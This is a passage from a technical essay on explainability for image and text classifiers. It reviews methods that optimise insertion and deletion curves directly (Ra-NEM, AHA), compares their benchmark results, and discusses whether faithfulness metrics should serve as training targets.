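Deletion has a different optimum, the order 1, 3, 2, and no order in this example is optimal for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Zhou and Shah suggest that one explanation could be optimal for both, because their searched order came first on both, but coming first among seven explanations doesn't make an order optimal.

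One option is to give up the single ranking. In 2021, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* searched for text explanations with a separate set of words for each of several sizes, so the sets needn't be nested. On six datasets and with equal computing budgets, its "parallel local search" was the only method that consistently beat random search. It led the next-best method by up to 5.4 percentage points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness. The sets may contradict each other, so they are harder to read than a single ranking, but they are closer to how the model behaves.

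Møller and colleagues concede that nested best sets are "arguably unrealistic for many real world models", but argue that anyone who shows a single map implicitly assumes them. I don't think that follows. A single map makes the explanation's sets nested, but someone can publish one as a compromise without believing that the model's best sets are nested.

### Ra-NEM

Searching separately for every input is slow for images with thousands of pixels. Ra-NEM, the method of Møller and colleagues, trains a second network to predict a good ranking. The network reads the internal activations of the model it explains, and the model itself stays unchanged. Each training step works as follows:

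1. Draw a random number k. The insertion area is the average output over all values of k, which is also the expected output for a random k. Raising the output for random values of k therefore raises the area, without computing the whole curve.
2. Add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every score and keep the k features with the highest totals. This "Gumbel top-k trick" is equivalent to drawing k features one after another without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores.
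3. Replace all other features and run the model on the result.
4. Adjust the second network so that the probability of the predicted class rises.

Because of the noise, the trick sometimes keeps lower-ranked features. For example, if the exponentials of three scores are in the ratio 5:3:2 and k is 2, it keeps features 1 and 2 in 51% of draws, features 1 and 3 in 33%, and features 2 and 3 in 16%.

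Step 4 needs a gradient, but a tiny change in a score usually leaves the top k the same, so the gradient would be zero. Ra-NEM therefore uses the all-or-nothing selection to compute the output and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. In the approximation, each feature is included to a degree that depends on how far its score is above or below the cut-off.

Møller and colleagues draw six values of k per image, which gives only a rough estimate. By their error bound, estimating an area to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 185 values if the curve spans the range from 0 to 1. Training can still work because the errors average out over many images. With one value of k instead of six, the score on ResNet50 fell from 0.607 to 0.520.

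Ra-NEM was trained on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and tested on 1,000 others. Training took 12 to 16 minutes per model. The scores are the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, with a blurred baseline for insertion and a black one for deletion. IBA limits how much information from the input reaches the model. NEMt is an earlier, related method to Ra-NEM that predicts a set of important pixels without ranking them.

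| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | Vision transformer | Average | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.004 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | – | 0.455 | 0.240 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 | 0.005 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 | 12.835 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 | 0.092 |

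Ra-NEM came first on three models but fifth of nine on VGG16, where methods that were not trained on the curve beat it by a wide margin. Møller and colleagues think this is because Ra-NEM predicts its map without testing changes to the image, and so sometimes highlights the wrong area. Its lead over RISE on ResNet50 is also less secure than it looks, because five repeated training runs scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the 0.607 in the table.

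Another comparison in the paper exaggerates Ra-NEM's lead. It sets Ra-NEM's score on ResNet50, 0.607, beside scores for gradient methods that match those methods' averages over all four models. Ra-NEM's own average is 0.494. The best of the gradient methods, an improved version of integrated gradients, averages 0.407, so Ra-NEM still leads, but by less than half the margin in the paper's comparison.

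Møller and colleagues also report that the ranking of methods is stable under different baselines, but only Ra-NEM's first place was stable. On ConvNeXt, RISE beat integrated gradients with each of the noise, black and blur baselines, but integrated gradients beat RISE in the main results for the same model, which mix blur and black.

In tests outside its training, Ra-NEM's maps changed least on average when the team added slight noise to the images. They changed almost completely when the team randomised the model's weights, as they should, but this was nearly guaranteed because Ra-NEM receives the image only through the model's activations. A third test measured how much of a picture had to be replaced to change ResNet50's prediction: 17% for Ra-NEM, 24% for RISE and 31% for integrated gradients. This test included no other methods, and it closely resembles the deletion score.

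Zhou and Shah optimised the insertion and deletion curves directly for text four years before Møller and colleagues presented Ra-NEM. Møller and colleagues nevertheless say that, to their knowledge, no earlier method had directly optimised either curve. Ra-NEM was not the first such method for images either. Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, describe MDA, which orders the patches of an image one by one. It adds whichever patch raises the output most until the output reaches 90% of its original value, and then orders the remaining patches for deletion. It also sets the sizes of the scores to do well on the MAS. Walker, Jha and Ewetz also claim to be the first. Ra-NEM's new contribution is to combine a random k with the Gumbel top-k trick.

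### Learning to rank by soft sorting

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, also trained a network on the two curves. Their method, AHA, makes the sorting itself smooth:

1. The explaining network gives every pixel a score, and the program averages the scores within the squares of a grid.
2. For N squares, each rank gets a target value, from 1 for the top rank down to 1/N for the bottom one. The program measures how close each square's score is to each target and adds some random noise.
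3. It turns these distances into a table of shares, rescaling the rows and columns in turn until every one of them sums to 1. (This is the Gumbel–Sinkhorn method.) A square might be 70% in rank 1 and 30% in rank 2.
4. A square's shares in ranks 1 to k add up to its degree of membership in the top k. The program fades each square towards the baseline by that degree.
5. Training lowers the deletion area and raises the insertion area, both estimated from 16 steps, with a small penalty for isolated peaks.

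Smoothing brings the sizes of the scores back in. With two squares and no noise, the square with the higher score has a share in rank 1 of

1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁ − a₂)/(2τ))),

where a₁ and a₂ are the scores and τ controls the smoothness. With τ = 1, a gap of 0.3 between the scores gives a share of 0.54, and a gap of 4 gives 0.88. The order is the same in both cases, but the first mask is a blur of both squares and the second mostly selects one. AHA therefore learns to spread its scores apart. A large gap only means that the network separates the squares firmly, not that one contributes much more than the other.

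Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA on the ImageNet training images and tested it on all 50,000 validation images, averaging over black, grey and blurred baselines. They also tested a refined version, which takes three further training steps on each image before explaining it. TIS, a competing method, builds masks from the model's internal representation of the image, runs the model with each mask, and sums the masks, weighted by the resulting outputs. The first three columns of numbers give insertion area minus deletion area, and the last two are for ViT-B/16.

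| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ConvNeXt | Average drop, % (lower is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, refined | 0.527 | 0.482 | 0.450 | 12.5 | 0.547 |
| AHA | 0.473 | 0.418 | 0.417 | 15.9 | 0.016 |
| TIS | 0.496 | 0.439 | – | 11.2 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 0.397 | – | 48.7 | 13.645 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.369 | 0.365 | – | 22.9 | 0.251 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.212 | 0.296 | 0.352 | 84.3 | 0.014 |

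Without refinement, AHA scored worse than TIS on both vision transformers, even though TIS doesn't optimise the curves. AHA is about 70 times faster per image, but its training takes 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. It saves time overall only after about 14,000 explanations compared with TIS, or 1,200 compared with MDA.

AHA did not train for the average drop test, which multiplies the image by the map, scaled from 0 to 1, and measures how far the output falls. TIS did best, and MDA did badly although it orders patches specifically for insertion and deletion. The test depends on the sizes of the scores, and a map that leaves the whole image at full brightness would get a perfect result, so MDA's result doesn't show that its order is bad.

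Schinagl and colleagues ran three more such tests on AHA without refinement. It came first on ROAD, with 0.555 against 0.543 for TIS and 0.498 for MDA. On the MAS it scored 0.471, second to the 0.497 of MDA, whose scores are designed around that metric. It also came second to MDA at outlining objects, which is a test of plausibility. ROAD is the most relevant of the three to faithfulness, but it also removes pixels in ranked order, so it mainly tests whether AHA still does better when the removed pixels are filled in differently.

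### A map that doesn't consult the model

AHA's explaining network processes the image with DINOv3, a separate pretrained vision model. Unlike Ra-NEM, it does not use the activations of the model it explains. After training, an unrefined AHA map depends only on the image and the class, so randomising the explained model's weights would not change the map for a given class.

Schinagl and colleagues show a milder version of this problem. They retrained an ImageNet classifier with a small white circle added to every training picture of sunglasses, and it learned to use the circle. An AHA network trained for the original classifier still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. Refinement, which runs the new classifier, gradually shifted the map to the circle. The paper rightly presents this as a strength of refinement, but it also shows that the unrefined map, made without running the new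 classifier, can miss what that classifier uses.

AHA networks were also tested on classifiers they weren't trained for. On correctly classified images, a network trained for ViT-B/32 scored 0.650 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.715 for the network trained for ViT-B/16. The ViT-B/32 network still did better than MDA, which scored 0.624 even though it optimises its order on the explained model for every image.

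Schinagl and colleagues expect such transfer because accurate classifiers tend to rely on similar parts of an object. That may well be true of these two classifiers, but it also means that a good guess of the object's location is enough to get most of the available score. A user checking whether a model relies on something unusual therefore can't count on a high-scoring explanation to show it.

### Whether a metric should be a training target

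The case for optimising is that if faithfulness means that removing the top features changes the output quickly, the order that changes it fastest is by definition the most faithful. On this view, gradients, LIME and other methods are indirect ways of looking for that order, and searching for it directly is the principled approach. Møller and colleagues add that the order with the best insertion curve keeps as much of the model's output as possible for every number of features, which is what many people want from a short explanation.

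Zhou and Shah favour optimising, but they also give the best reason for caution, which is that any explanation method is optimal for some metric. For instance, no method can beat LIME on a metric defined as the negative distance from LIME's scores. Being optimal for a metric therefore counts in a method's favour only to the extent that there are independent reasons to trust that metric.

For the insertion and deletion curves, those reasons are incomplete. The curves depend on how a model handles unnatural inputs, and *Back to the Baseline* calls deletion too dependent on the baseline to be reliable. Schinagl and colleagues themselves describe both metrics as proxies with known shortcomings. An optimiser is more likely than an ordinary method to find those shortcomings, because it keeps whatever raises the score. To limit this, Møller and colleagues train with three baselines and random values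 of k, and Schinagl and colleagues rank squares of varying size instead of single pixels. These precautions make it harder to exploit one fill or grid. They don't help with the example above, because it involves no model error and the best insertion order still starts with a feature that made no difference to the prediction.

I think using the curves as a training target is reasonable, as long as they are no longer the main evidence for the result. When a method is trained on insertion, a high insertion score mostly shows that the training worked.

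Other evidence is harder to find for explanations than for predictions. Zhou and Shah note that a classifier's accuracy depends on labels that the classifier can't see, whereas deletion and insertion need only the model and the input, both of which are available to the explanation method. Tests with planted words or white circles do have a hidden answer, but they cover only the kinds of behaviour that someone has thought of planting. Zhou and Shah would therefore rather test whether explanations help people do something, such as notice that a model relies on an irrelevant clue. They cite several studies that cast doubt on whether current explanations do. In the meningitis example, such a test would count how often physicians catch a prediction based on the name of the ward, with and without the explanation.
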